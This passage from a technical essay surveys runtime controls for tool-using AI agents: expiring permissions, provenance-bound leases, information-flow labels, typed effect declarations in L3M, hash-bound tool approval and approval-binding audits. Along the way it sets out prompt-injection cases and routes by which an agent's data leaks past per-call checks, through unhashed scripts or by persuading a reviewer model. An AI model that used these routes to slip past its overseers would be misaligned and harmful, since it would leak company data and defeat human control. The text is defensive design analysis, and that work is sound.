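As Zhang describes these workflows, the model never builds a tool and then uses it. In the data analysis workflow, the model wrote a script, but the model lacked permission to use a shell and the evaluator never ran the script. The evidence about created tools therefore comes from the scripted tasks, which Zhang designed along with the runtime. Zhang says the results apply only to the cases tested, with one model configuration.

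The paper is clear about what Agent libOS does not do:

- It does not stop hidden instructions from changing a model's plan, or prevent a harmful action that the agent's permissions allow.
- It is not a sandbox at the level of the operating system, and the restrictions on TypeScript code do not amount to a proof of confinement.
- It can't undo an effect in the outside world. If the runtime crashes after sending a payment request, for example, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically send the request again.
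- It does not control what a recipient does with data after receiving it.
- Its records are not safe from an administrator who can edit the database directly.

### Authority that ends before the task does

An agent may keep a token after it no longer needs it. For example, it might need to edit one extra file to fix a bug, then spend hours on other work while still able to edit that file. *Lingering Authority* is named after this problem, and PORTICO is a way to end such permissions once they are no longer needed.

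In the paper's running example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to `src/api.py`, the file's test and the command that runs tests. It then finds that the setting also affects `src/serialization.py`. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The agent requests access to the second file. A contract written before the task lists that file as available on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles, one for reading and one for writing.
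2. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
3. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles before the model's next turn.
4. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses the call. The agent needs a fresh event, such as a new phase or a person's approval, to get access again.

Throughout the task, the agent cannot read `notes/packaging.md`, because the contract has no rule that would allow it. PORTICO accepts only trusted events as a reason to close or renew a permission. A test run that PORTICO launched itself counts, but the model writing that it has finished does not. If $V_t$ is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn $t$, and PORTICO registers the closing event for permission $\alpha$ at turn $c$, the requirement is

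$$\forall t \geq c,\ \alpha \notin V_t$$

A new permission for the same file counts as a different $\alpha$.

The main experiment compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same turns but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all 10 tasks within scope. When the agent then tried to reread a file whose permission had ended, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other version allowed all 10. In six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, PORTICO allowed none and the other version allowed all six. The results were the same in six cases with a live model, which covered file writes, changes to a code repository and network requests.

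The clean split follows almost directly from the test's design, because one version had revocation switched off and the test consisted of trying to reuse old permissions. In the live cases, a planted instruction told the model to reuse them. The results confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own. On 14 tasks in real code repositories, the agent caused no forbidden effects under any of the six setups, including full access.

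Expiring permissions also leave some tasks unfinished. On a set of coding tasks that often needed extra files, the agent finished 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with either a fixed allowlist or a coarse sandbox. On real repositories, in runs with several models, it finished 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models didn't request access again. The paper did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which could easily be the bigger problem for a company with hundreds of kinds of task.

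Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, limit permissions more tightly with a system called IntentCap. It grants a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation with particular arguments, which the agent uses up by acting on it. The lease also records where each argument came from. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and then report an issue in a named code repository. The text of the issue may draw on the PDFs, but the repository name must come from the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, IntentCap denies the lease, even though the agent has permission to create an issue.

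Much as in Progent, a language model drafts each lease and a fixed program checks it. In IntentCap, the program checks that the lease permits no more than the user authorized. IntentCap also translates leases into operating-system rules for files, programs and network access, so in principle they cover scripts as well as named tools.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. It also had a permission available for all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. The researchers then tested whether an argument's origin mattered by treating the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and tool results as one trusted source. With this change, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). This is good evidence that origins matter for these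 events, many of which come from benchmarks about planted instructions.

However, replayed events can't change in response to a defence. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a working agent, how much delay the checks add, or what happens when an attacker targets the labelling. The PORTICO experiments are smaller, but they include live agents and show how much work gets lost. IntentCap has no comparable figure for completed tasks.

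Expiry also helps when an agent keeps its tools. The reporting agent can save `reconcile` in March and reuse it in April, but any handle or lease stored in the script will have expired. The company has to grant access again for April's files, which gives it a chance to notice if the tool now requests different access.

### When permitted operations add up to harm

All of these systems can allow every step of a harmful sequence. The reporting agent has permission to read the company's ledger, because it prepares the monthly report, and to fetch exchange rates from one approved host. If it puts the ledger's figures into the web address it requests, the host receives them, even though each operation has a valid token and a plausible purpose.

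Checking each request separately cannot solve this. If the check permits reading the ledger and permits a certain request to the approved host, it must also permit the read followed by the request, because the request is identical whether or not the agent has read the ledger. Searching the address for ledger figures would catch a careless leak, but an agent can encode the figures in many ways. The check needs some record of what happened earlier.

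Ji and colleagues describe the same problem on phones, where one app can read a user's email credentials, another can use the internet, and together they can send the credentials away. With an agent, the danger is greatest when it can access private data, read text from strangers and communicate externally. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Noyan adopts the term. A tool the agent has built makes such combinations easier to repeat, because one script can both read and send in a single call.

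### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them when the data is about to leave. Agent libOS applies such a check in addition to its six conditions. Leaving out the steps that establish where the data came from, the rule for sending it to destination $s$ is

$$\big(\mathrm{clear}(s,\ell) \vee \mathrm{release}(p,x,s,\mathcal{V},\ell)\big) \wedge \big(\mathrm{integrity}(\ell) \succeq \mathrm{minIntegrity}(r)\big)$$

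Here $x$ is the data, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of sources behind it and $\ell$ is their combined label. When the agent mixes data from several sources, the runtime gives the result the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity among them. The operator lists the highest sensitivity each destination may receive. A request fails if the data is too sensitive for its destination, though for some destinations a person can authorize a single release of that exact data. The integrity condition applies separately, even to an authorized release, and can stop data from an untrusted web page from triggering an important operation.

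In the ledger example, anything the agent produces after reading the ledger inherits its "confidential" label. The exchange-rate host may receive only ordinary data, so the runtime now refuses the request, however the agent encoded the data.

The runtime also refuses harmless requests. Once the agent has the ledger in its context, a request for the euro rate is labeled confidential, even if the model didn't use the ledger to write it. Zhang chose this cautious rule because the runtime can't reliably tell which parts of its context a model has used. To avoid these refusals, the company could have the agent fetch all its exchange rates before opening the ledger. Otherwise someone might have to approve each request, which would mean 40 prompts for 40 rates. The company that hosts the language model also counts as a destination, so the operator has to clear it for confidential data before the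 agent can work on the ledger.

Labels also depend on the operator's list. If someone at the company clears the exchange-rate host for confidential data to get rid of the prompts, the leak goes through. Labels also don't limit what an authorized shell does with the data it receives.

Ji and colleagues label tools instead. Their system, SEAgent, builds a graph of each round of work, with an arrow for every exchange between the user, agents, tools and databases. A policy describes a forbidden path through the graph. One policy blocks the tool `send_email` if the agent has already used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions after the agent has received unverified content from outside.

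SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks Ji and colleagues used, and they report that false alarms were rare in most settings. To limit false alarms, SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each round, and a language model selects which earlier items to restore. Without that reset, an ordinary web search could make a later, unrelated request look suspicious.

The design fits an agent with a fixed set of tools better than one that builds its own. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, and ideally the developer labels them. Nobody has labelled `reconcile`, and SEAgent allows any action that matches no policy. If a created tool read personal data and sent it out in a single call, the graph would contain one tool, but the policy requires two to match. The email policy also wouldn't cover data sent through a web request. To use SEAgent with created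 tools, a company would need to label each one before its first use or, better, record each of its effects as a separate step.

### Rules against pairs of permissions

A simpler approach is to forbid certain combinations of permissions. Noyan tested this on 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. One rule removed the ability to make web requests from any agent that could also read uploaded files. Two others barred agents from combining database access with web requests or with outgoing email, except in departments whose work needs the combination.

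These rules backed up two other controls. Each department had a fixed maximum set of permissions, and a small language model, used as a classifier, predicted from the task description which permissions a task needed. Noyan weighted permissions by risk and measured how much of the total each control removed, compared with giving every agent all 15. The department limits alone removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But this measure also counts removed permissions that a task needed, and 23% of the test tasks lost at least one, above the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use.

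The pair rules added nothing on top of the classifier, because it never left a forbidden pair in place. To find out what they would do if an attacker got past it, Noyan applied them directly to the department limits:

| Department | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |
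| Other three departments | 0% | 0% |

This is a poor tradeoff, since 56 of the 57 tasks blocked across the three affected departments did not use both capabilities in the forbidden pair. In Data and Analytics, the rules blocked 28 tasks that needed web requests, though none involved an uploaded file. The agents there lost web access only because every department's agents could read uploads.

Noyan therefore suggests applying the rules while the agent works and blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first. In principle this would remove nearly all of those false alarms, but Noyan has not tested it. This approach would still block a harmless web request after a harmless database query, since a pair rule does not track whether any data passed from one to the other. Splitting "read database" into separate permissions for sensitive and ordinary data would help avoid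 such blocks.

Created tools and saved files also allow a leak to be spread across separate tasks. Suppose `reconcile` copies part of the ledger into an innocent-looking file in March, and a different tool sends that file to the exchange-rate host in April. A pair rule that resets with each task would treat the file as ordinary in April. Agent libOS attaches labels to specific file versions, so the data could still be identified a month later, provided the March write went through the runtime and not through a native `run_python`.

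## Created tools that must declare their permissions: the L3M runtime and its costs

Agent libOS gives tokens to a process, so every tool that the process runs can use all of them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built by researchers at Amazon in which each created tool must also declare the kinds of effect it needs. The harness checks the declaration against the code before it offers the tool to the model. A tool that only counts comments in files then cannot use the network, even if the agent that wrote it can.

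The declaration covers kinds of effect, not individual files. If the reporting agent moved to L3M, `reconcile` could declare that it only reads and writes files. But it would still use the agent's file token, so it could overwrite the other reports in the folder, as it could in Agent libOS.

### Effect classes and tokens

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Like many languages, Lean gives every value a type, such as number or text. Lean rejects a program before it runs if the program uses a value of the wrong type, such as text where a function expects a number. L3M uses these type checks to enforce permissions.

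An effect class is a group of operations on one part of the outside world, such as `FsReadEffects` for reading files or `NetEffects` for web requests. A tool can reach files or the network only through these operations, and each operation requires a token as an input. The network token lists the hosts it is valid for. Only the module that defines a kind of token can create one, so a tool cannot make its own. Code that makes a web request without a network token is invalid because the call is missing a required input.

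At the start of a session, the harness creates a token for each permission in the agent's grant, which is a record of what the agent may do. A person writes the grant for the first agent, and an agent that starts a helper can pass on the same permissions or fewer. The code that carries out an operation checks the token's scope again. This catches, for example, a file path that looks harmless but leads out of the permitted folder through a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to another location.

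### Three checks on a new program

An agent adds a tool by saving a Lean program in a folder of its own. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of `todos.lean`, which counts the comments marked "TODO" in a software project. Ordinary code scans the files, and the model reads only a summary. Otherwise the agent would have to go through the files itself, which would use model calls and context space for every file.

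The agent needs no approval to write the file. The next time the agent starts, the harness puts the program through three checks:

1. **The seal** restricts the program's form and vocabulary. The program has to be a single expression, without certain Lean features that could run code while Lean is still processing the file. The harness checks the form first, because rejecting a program after that code had run would be too late. It then checks the definitions that the program uses. The program cannot create tokens, call the operating system directly or use definitions that Lean marks as unsafe. It also cannot use `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept a missing proof.
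2. **The type** limits the program to the effects it declares. A program has to list its effect classes, which Eisenach and colleagues call its footprint. L3M makes 11 classes available to created programs, and each program can use the operations only of those it has listed.
3. **The coverage test** compares the footprint with the agent's tokens. The harness offers the program to the model only if the tokens cover every class in the footprint. Built-in tools have to pass the same test.

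The TODO counter lists only `FsReadEffects`, so it passes all three checks and the model gets a new tool called `Program_todos`. Suppose the agent later edits the program to fetch a web page as well, but leaves the footprint unchanged. The fetch operation belongs to `NetEffects`, which the program hasn't listed, so the program fails Lean's type check and the harness does not load it.

The agent could fix the error by adding `NetEffects` to the footprint. What happens then depends on its grant:

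| Version of the program | Agent's network permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files and declares it | None | Loads and runs |
| Also fetches a page without declaring it | None or one host | Fails the type check |
| Also fetches a page and declares it | None | Passes the type check, but the model never sees the tool |
| Also fetches a page and declares it | One host | Loads, and can fetch only from that host |

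A created program has no operation for running a shell. It can start helper agents, but only under the same limits as the agent that wrote it. An agent can therefore build and use new tools without having a general-purpose execution tool. The company with the reporting agent could not remove `run_python` without also losing `reconcile.py`. With L3M, it could remove Python and keep the tool, provided the agent could rewrite it in Lean.

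Other researchers also check an agent's code before it runs. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) presents a harness in which agents write policies for their own execution, and a verifier must show that each policy satisfies set rules before it loads. In *LACUNA* (2026), a compiler limits generated code to the permissions available at the point where it will run and stops the code from keeping them. For example, a snippet can use a file permission to read a file, but it cannot return an object that would let later code continue reading.

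### Which calls need review

L3M also uses the footprint to decide which calls need review. Every effect class has a rating for how far the harness can undo its effects, and a tool gets the rating of its least reversible class. However, a tool needs no review if tokens limit the reach of every class it uses, because a person already approved that reach when setting the tokens' scope.

| Effect | Can the harness undo it? | Does a token limit its reach? | Reviewed by default? |
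|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files in the agent's folders | Nothing to undo | Yes | No |
| Changing files in the agent's folders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetching from approved hosts | No | Yes | No |
| Uploading code to approved repositories | No | Yes | No |
| Running a shell command in a sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Signing requests to Amazon's cloud services | No | No | Yes |

Eisenach and colleagues call a tool "tame" if the harness can undo its effects or a token limits them in advance. The harness makes file changes undoable by saving the old contents in Git, a version control system, before a tool overwrites them. Rewinding the agent to an earlier turn restores those files but cannot undo a web request or an upload.

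Calls that need review go to a second model before any person sees them. Users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to a report that Eisenach and colleagues cite, so asking a person about every call may achieve little. L3M's review works like this:

1. The reviewer reads the call and the agent's reason for making it, and judges it safe or unsafe. It can also suggest another way to do the work.
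2. The agent keeps the call, switches to another method or withdraws it. If it keeps a call that the reviewer judged safe, the harness runs the call.
3. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer judged unsafe, it has to defend it. By default, the reviewer then gives one more verdict.
4. If they still disagree, a person decides. In an unattended session the operator sets the answer in advance, and the default is to refuse.

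For example, if an agent asks to search a project's files with a shell command, the reviewer can point to L3M's built-in search tool, which does the same job without review. If the reviewer is unavailable or gives no clear verdict, the harness treats the call as unsafe. Eisenach and colleagues regard the review as an extra precaution and rely on the tokens to set the actual limits.

### Leaks through permitted effects

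The ledger leak remains possible in L3M. If `reconcile` declares both file reading and web requests, and tokens limit both, the tool is tame and can send the figures to the exchange-rate host without review. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge this gap and outline a way to track how much private information each agent has read and sent, but they have not built it.

For now, a company can divide the work between two agents. One can read the ledger but has no network access, and the other has network access but cannot read the ledger. They communicate only by messages. Let $S$ be the private data, $M$ everything the first agent sends to the second, $E$ everything the second sends to the outside world, and $Z$ the public information available. The second agent knows about the private data only through the messages, so it cannot reveal more than they do, however many web requests it makes:

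$$I(S;E \mid Z) \leq I(S;M \mid Z)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another to someone who already knows $Z$. If the messages always total $k$ bytes, they can carry, and therefore leak, at most $8k$ bits. If the first agent always asks for 20 exchange rates using three-letter currency codes, $k$ is 60 and at most 480 bits can leak, which is enough for a few account balances but not for the whole ledger.

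The bound fails if the second agent can learn something from the timing or number of messages, or from a shared file. L3M does not enforce a limit on $k$ either, so the company would have to set up and maintain these conditions itself.

A created program can also keep hostile text away from an agent. In another of the paper's examples, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can submit. Its program fetches a report and gives it to a new helper agent that has no access to the project or the network. The program sends the helper one question about the report, converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and returns only that word. Hidden instructions in the report can make the answer wrong, but each call can pass at most $\log_2 3$ (about 1.6) bits from the report to the agent that acts on the answer.

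L3M's types record that a program reads files and uses the network, but not whether data from the files ends up in a web request. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses such leaks. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes code in Scala, another language with a detailed type system. Confidential documents arrive in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process their contents only with functions that the compiler has confirmed cannot access files, use the network or have any other outside effect. For example, an agent can write code that compares confidential contracts and passes the differences to a separate model for a summary, without the agent seeing the text.

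### What the proofs cover

Some of L3M's checks come with mathematical proofs, which Lean verifies when developers build the software. The proofs concern the code that actually runs, so a change to the code that breaks a proved property stops the build. But each proof covers a particular check, and a claim about the whole system also depends on things that no one has proved:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
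| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Proved for the text of the path, with a separate check for symbolic links as the agent works |
| A new helper's grant never exceeds that of the agent that starts it | Proved |
| The harness creates a token only for a permission in the grant | Proved |
| Code cannot forge a token | Checked automatically in every build, but not proved |
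| A created program uses only approved definitions | Proved for the definitions it names directly |
| The harness can restore a file that a tool has changed | Proved, assuming Git returns the contents it saved |
| The three checks fully confine a malicious program | Argued from the design and tested, but not proved |

The last claim matters most for created tools. Lean has to process a program's source code to work out its types, and an attacker may have influenced that code. A fault at this stage could let the code act before the checks are complete. The restrictions on the program's form are meant to prevent this, but Eisenach and colleagues say there is no proof that malicious source code cannot affect the computer while L3M loads it. A company that expects deliberate attacks would still have good reason to run L3M inside a virtual machine.

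L3M also relies on Lean itself, the Linux kernel, Git and the code that carries out each operation. TACIT similarly relies on the Scala compiler, its own library and the program that runs the compiled code. People can inspect this trusted code in advance in both systems, whereas the agent may write new tools every day. L3M's proofs don't establish whether a permitted action is a good idea, and they don't cover an unsandboxed shell if the operator grants one.

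### What agents lose without a shell

Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost of these limits on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Each task comes with its own environment and a set of tests that check the result, as *Terminal-Bench* (2026) explains. The researchers used 37 tasks and gave the agent three attempts at each, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. Claude Opus 5 ran the agent in every setup. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of its three attempts:

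| Setup | Pass@3 | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M without a shell or created programs | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

(Tokens here are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not permissions.)

The second and third rows show the effect of removing general-purpose execution, because the harness was otherwise the same. Pass@3 fell from 41.7% to 27.0%, and Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell does on these tasks. The number of successful attempts fell proportionally further, by about half, from 34 to 18. The number of successful attempts is more relevant to a company that will run each job once and use the result.

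The trial had too few tasks to measure the loss precisely. The gap in pass@3 is about five tasks. Even if the agent solved every task with the shell that it solved without it, plus five more, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16 if the shell made no difference. (The 41.7% figure matches 15 tasks out of 36, but no whole number out of 37, so that setup may be missing a result.) A shell should help with command-line work, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The loss could well be smaller for an agent that mostly reads spreadsheets and writes reports, but the trial did not include such work.

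The trial provides even less evidence about the value of created programs. The agent solved 27.0% of tasks with them and 24.3% without them, a difference of one task in 37. It used created programs in five of its 18 successful attempts without a shell, but it might have succeeded anyway. The researchers did not tune the instructions to encourage the agent to write programs, so the result may understate how useful the programs could be.

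### Why Claude Code did better

The 17.8-percentage-point gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell does not measure how much permission limits reduce performance. L3M's sandboxed shell had no network access, unlike Claude Code's. The two harnesses also give the model different instructions and tools, and manage its context differently. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and agent program because the program can affect the result.

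Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M's instructions, tool descriptions or context management for any benchmark, and they expect its results to improve. L3M used about 7.7 million tokens per successful attempt both with and without a shell, compared with 4.43 million for Claude Code, although all three setups made about 53 model calls. The extra tokens therefore seem to come from L3M's untuned prompts and context management rather than from the limits on the agent's authority.

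Tuning can make a large difference. In *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026), agents improved their own harnesses and were then tested on held-out tasks from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Pass rates rose by 14 to 21 percentage points for three models, without any change to the models themselves. Those agents started with a minimal harness, so L3M may have less room to improve. It is also unclear whether tuning would narrow the gap between L3M with a shell and L3M without one, since better instructions could help both.

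The choice of tasks may also have favoured Claude Code. The researchers chose only tasks that Claude Code had finished in a median of an hour or less in a public run. The full benchmark is larger. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which the trial used, kept all but eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0. Terminal-Bench now gives agents eight hours for each task, so the trial doesn't show how L3M would do on longer jobs, where reusable tools might be more useful.

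Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in performance when agents write code for TACIT. This doesn't contradict the L3M results, because the TACIT experiments tested whether models could write working code that satisfied the type checker, while the L3M trial removed the shell. An agent that can write code in a restricted language may still fail a task because it needs to run a program that the restrictions exclude.

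### What the review costs

Two further setups kept L3M's shell but sent every shell call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, for review. With nobody there to settle disagreements, one setup approved all the disputed calls and the other refused them. Pass@3 was 40.5% with approval and 43.2% with refusal, compared with 41.7% without review. Each result differs from the one without review by about one task, so the trial shows no clear effect on success.

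With the review, an average attempt took about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens, though the reviewer's tokens were cheaper. Each reviewed call also took a median of 8.6 seconds longer.

The reviewer judged about two thirds of the shell calls safe straight away. The agent switched to a tame tool for about 6% of calls and withdrew another 2%. When the agent defended a call that the reviewer had judged unsafe, the reviewer changed its verdict about nine times in ten. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that would have gone to a person. Each review added about 2.6 model calls, which implies roughly 20 reviews in a successful attempt. At that rate, a person would have answered about one question for every two attempts.

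That is a manageable number of questions, but the trial did not measure how much protection the review provides. The tasks were ordinary work, and Eisenach and colleagues do not report how many harmful calls the reviewer stopped or let through. A reviewer that reverses its decision nine times in ten may have been too cautious at first, or it may be too easy to persuade. To find out, researchers would need to include some harmful calls and have the agent argue for those too.

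## Reviewing a created tool as a new permission

L3M's second model reviews individual calls. A company can instead review the tool itself, once, as a request for permission. The agent can write the tool, but the harness does not run it, or runs it with almost no authority, until a person, another model or a fixed program approves it. The agent that wrote the tool must not be able to supply that approval.

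Li and colleagues propose a gate of this kind for OpenClaw's extensions. Before an extension inherits any authority, a governance layer would check who published it, what permissions it declares, where it came from, whether anyone has vouched for it and whether anyone has since revoked it. They leave the design as a research problem, and note that a gate also fails if it makes legitimate extensions impractical.

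Many existing approval checks focus more on a created tool's quality than on what it can access. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists four kinds: unit tests in a sandbox, a second model that judges whether the description is clear and whether it is redundant, formal proofs of safety rules, and human review. *Emergence World* requires a 70% vote for a proposed tool, then a review by a separate code review agent, then a final check by an administrator. The administrator checks whether the proposal contains any code only after the vote, so the agents may have voted on a description alone.

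### The steps, applied to `reconcile`

Suppose the company runs the reporting agent's Python in a sandbox with no network, and the agent now submits `reconcile` for approval.

1. The agent declares the tool's effects. `reconcile` reads the two files named in its arguments and writes one results file. It does not use the network or start other programs.
2. The reviewer compares the code with the declaration. The script imports a public data library and `helpers.py`, which the agent wrote for an earlier job, so the reviewer has to read the helper as well and fix the library's version.
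3. The reviewer approves a cryptographic hash of what they read. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same one.
4. The company grants the tool only the authority it declared, which is less than `run_python` has.
5. The harness withdraws the approval if anything the hash covers changes.

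The hash should cover more than the main script:

$$h = H(\text{code},\ \text{dependencies},\ \text{description},\ \text{declared effects})$$

Before each call, the harness recomputes $h$ and lets the tool use its authority only if the result matches the approved value. An even safer design has the harness keep and run its own copy of the approved files, so the agent cannot change a file between the check and the run.

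The description belongs in the hash because other agents will use it to choose the tool. For skills, the text can matter more than the code. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which students audited example skills before deciding whether to install them. One example was described as a way to reduce repeated confirmations during routine maintenance. A reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed its instruction to treat related follow-up actions as approved whenever a user asked for something like formatting or a test retry.

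### An edit that adds a network call

In April some of the invoices are in euros, so the agent adds a line to `reconcile` that fetches the exchange rate from the host the company has already approved. The hash no longer matches, so the harness keeps offering the March version. The April version can run only in the sandbox, where the fetch fails.

The reviewer now has one new line and one new effect to consider. The decision depends on what the script can put into the request. If it sends only a three-letter currency code, the reviewer can grant access to that host for requests of that form. If it also puts the invoice's text into the web address, the reviewer should send the script back.

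The network access added by this edit is new authority for the tool, even though the agent can already reach the same host with `http_get`. The harness can check and log each `http_get` request. If the script contacts the host directly, one call to `reconcile` could send 500 requests with the bank statement open in the same process, and the log would show only two file names.

Fixing a typo in a comment changes the hash too. A harness can approve such an edit automatically if the declared effects haven't changed and something enforces them, as L3M's type checks do. Without enforcement, the declaration is only the author's claim about the code, and someone has to read the code again.

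### Files that the hash leaves out

A hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 design decisions into rules developers can test, drawing mainly on Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. Under one of these rules, card P6, nothing in a project folder may run or grant permissions until the user trusts the folder. The card's recommended design ties the folder's hooks to a hash or to the exact command the user approved.

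Joshi lists an unsolved problem with this. The hash covers a hook's configuration, which typically names a script such as `check.sh`, but it doesn't cover the script itself. Anyone who can edit `check.sh` can therefore change what the hook does without changing the hash. This is one developer's account, so it doesn't show how common the gap is, but the same mistake is easy to make with created tools. If the approved record for `reconcile` contains only "run `reconcile.py` with two file names", a hash of that record will stay the same after any edit to the script.

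Saved approvals for commands have the same weakness. Joshi recommends that a standing permission to leave the sandbox match only the byte-identical command. That is sensible for `git push`, but the command `python reconcile.py` stays the same even when the file's contents change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever is in the script. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information; some reports involved both.

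The harness can hash every file the tool loads, but a list of imports may not include them all, because a Python program can load a module whose name it finds in a settings file. The harness can therefore run the approved tool in an environment that contains only the hashed files and the tool's inputs, so that it cannot load any others. The inputs change every month, so the reviewer still needs to reject any code that runs text from a bank statement as a program.

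### Do current runtimes keep an approval tied to what runs?

Hashing the tool does not help much if something can alter the call after a person approves it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. They divide this requirement into seven properties and audit ten agent runtimes (the software libraries and programs developers use to run agents) against six of them.

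They tested nine of the ten with a scripted stand-in for the model and judged the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. Two others have two approval mechanisms each, so the counts below are of mechanisms. They include only those the researchers could measure by running them.

| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can produce or reuse an approval | Treated as failing by design where approval code runs in the agent's own process, and not counted |
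| Effect binding | The action that runs is the one approved | 3 of 8 passed, 1 partly, 4 failed |
| Single use | One approval leads to at most one execution | 2 of 7 passed, 5 partly |
| Trusted display | Trusted code produces what the approver sees | Mostly left to the developer, judged by reading |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check who approved what | None, judged by reading |
| Scope integrity | A reusable approval covers only the arguments it was given for | Not part of the audit |
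| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval through sheer number of requests | None of 7 passed |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, the code-approval step in AutoGen, and MCP's Python library passed the effect-binding test. Google's ADK passed only partly, because someone who can write to its session store can still change the arguments. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI failed, though the researchers rate CrewAI's gap as minor. The five partial results on single use came from approvals that worked only once in normal operation but could be reused after someone rolled the run back to an earlier state.

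These results are for each library's default approval step, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. Kodathala and colleagues did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which many people use. When a library fails on binding, changing the call may still require access to the saved state or to the interface that resumes a paused run, so the model can't necessarily do it by itself.

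For created tools, passing a binding check may not be enough, because a runtime can keep the approved tool name and the two file names but run a version of `reconcile` that nobody reviewed. AutoGen's code-approval step comes closest to what a company needs, since a person approves the code and exactly that code runs. A registered tool needs its own hash in addition to whatever binds each call.

Kodathala and colleagues also built a reference design, ASU, which puts the approval on a separate machine. A gateway converts the agent's call to a standard form and stores it, the user's phone signs a hash of the stored call, and the gateway runs that call. If the agent sends different arguments afterwards, nothing runs. The gateway also uses the call itself to write the text shown to the approver, and labels the agent's explanation as untrusted.

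In tests, fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks without the gateway's text and 98% with it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test materials. No people took part, so the size of the effect on human reviewers is unknown. It still seems wise to show someone reviewing `reconcile` a list of changes and effects computed by the harness, with the agent's own summary below it.

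### Tying credentials to the whole agent

Reviewing tools one at a time misses other changes to an agent, such as a new system prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that install plugins, register tool servers, rewrite their own prompts or load newly trained models. After such a change, the agent's next call may come from a different configuration than the one the company authorized.

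Among the remedies they suggest is runtime attestation, in which a system proves what it is currently running. The harness would compute a digest, meaning a hash, of the agent's whole configuration:

$$d = H(\text{system prompt},\ \text{model},\ \text{tool inventory},\ \text{memory})$$

The agent's credentials would be valid only for that value of $d$. When the reporting agent registers `reconcile`, its tool inventory changes, which changes $d$, and the credentials stop working until someone authorizes the new configuration. Surapani and colleagues compare this to a measured boot, in which a computer starting up records a hash of each piece of software so that others can check what it loaded.

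But an agent's configuration changes all the time, mostly for harmless reasons. If the reporting agent saves a note that the March statement has 212 lines, its memory changes and its credentials lapse. An agent that saved 30 notes a day would need 30 new authorizations a day. The digest doesn't help anyone decide which ones to grant, because it changes just as completely for the note about the March statement as for a planted instruction to email the payroll file to a stranger.

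Surapani and colleagues recognize that natural-language content "must be hashed meaningfully", but they don't offer a method. A digest that ignored harmless rewording would depend on a judgment about meaning, probably made by another model, to decide which rewording is harmless. It would therefore lose the certainty that made a hash attractive.

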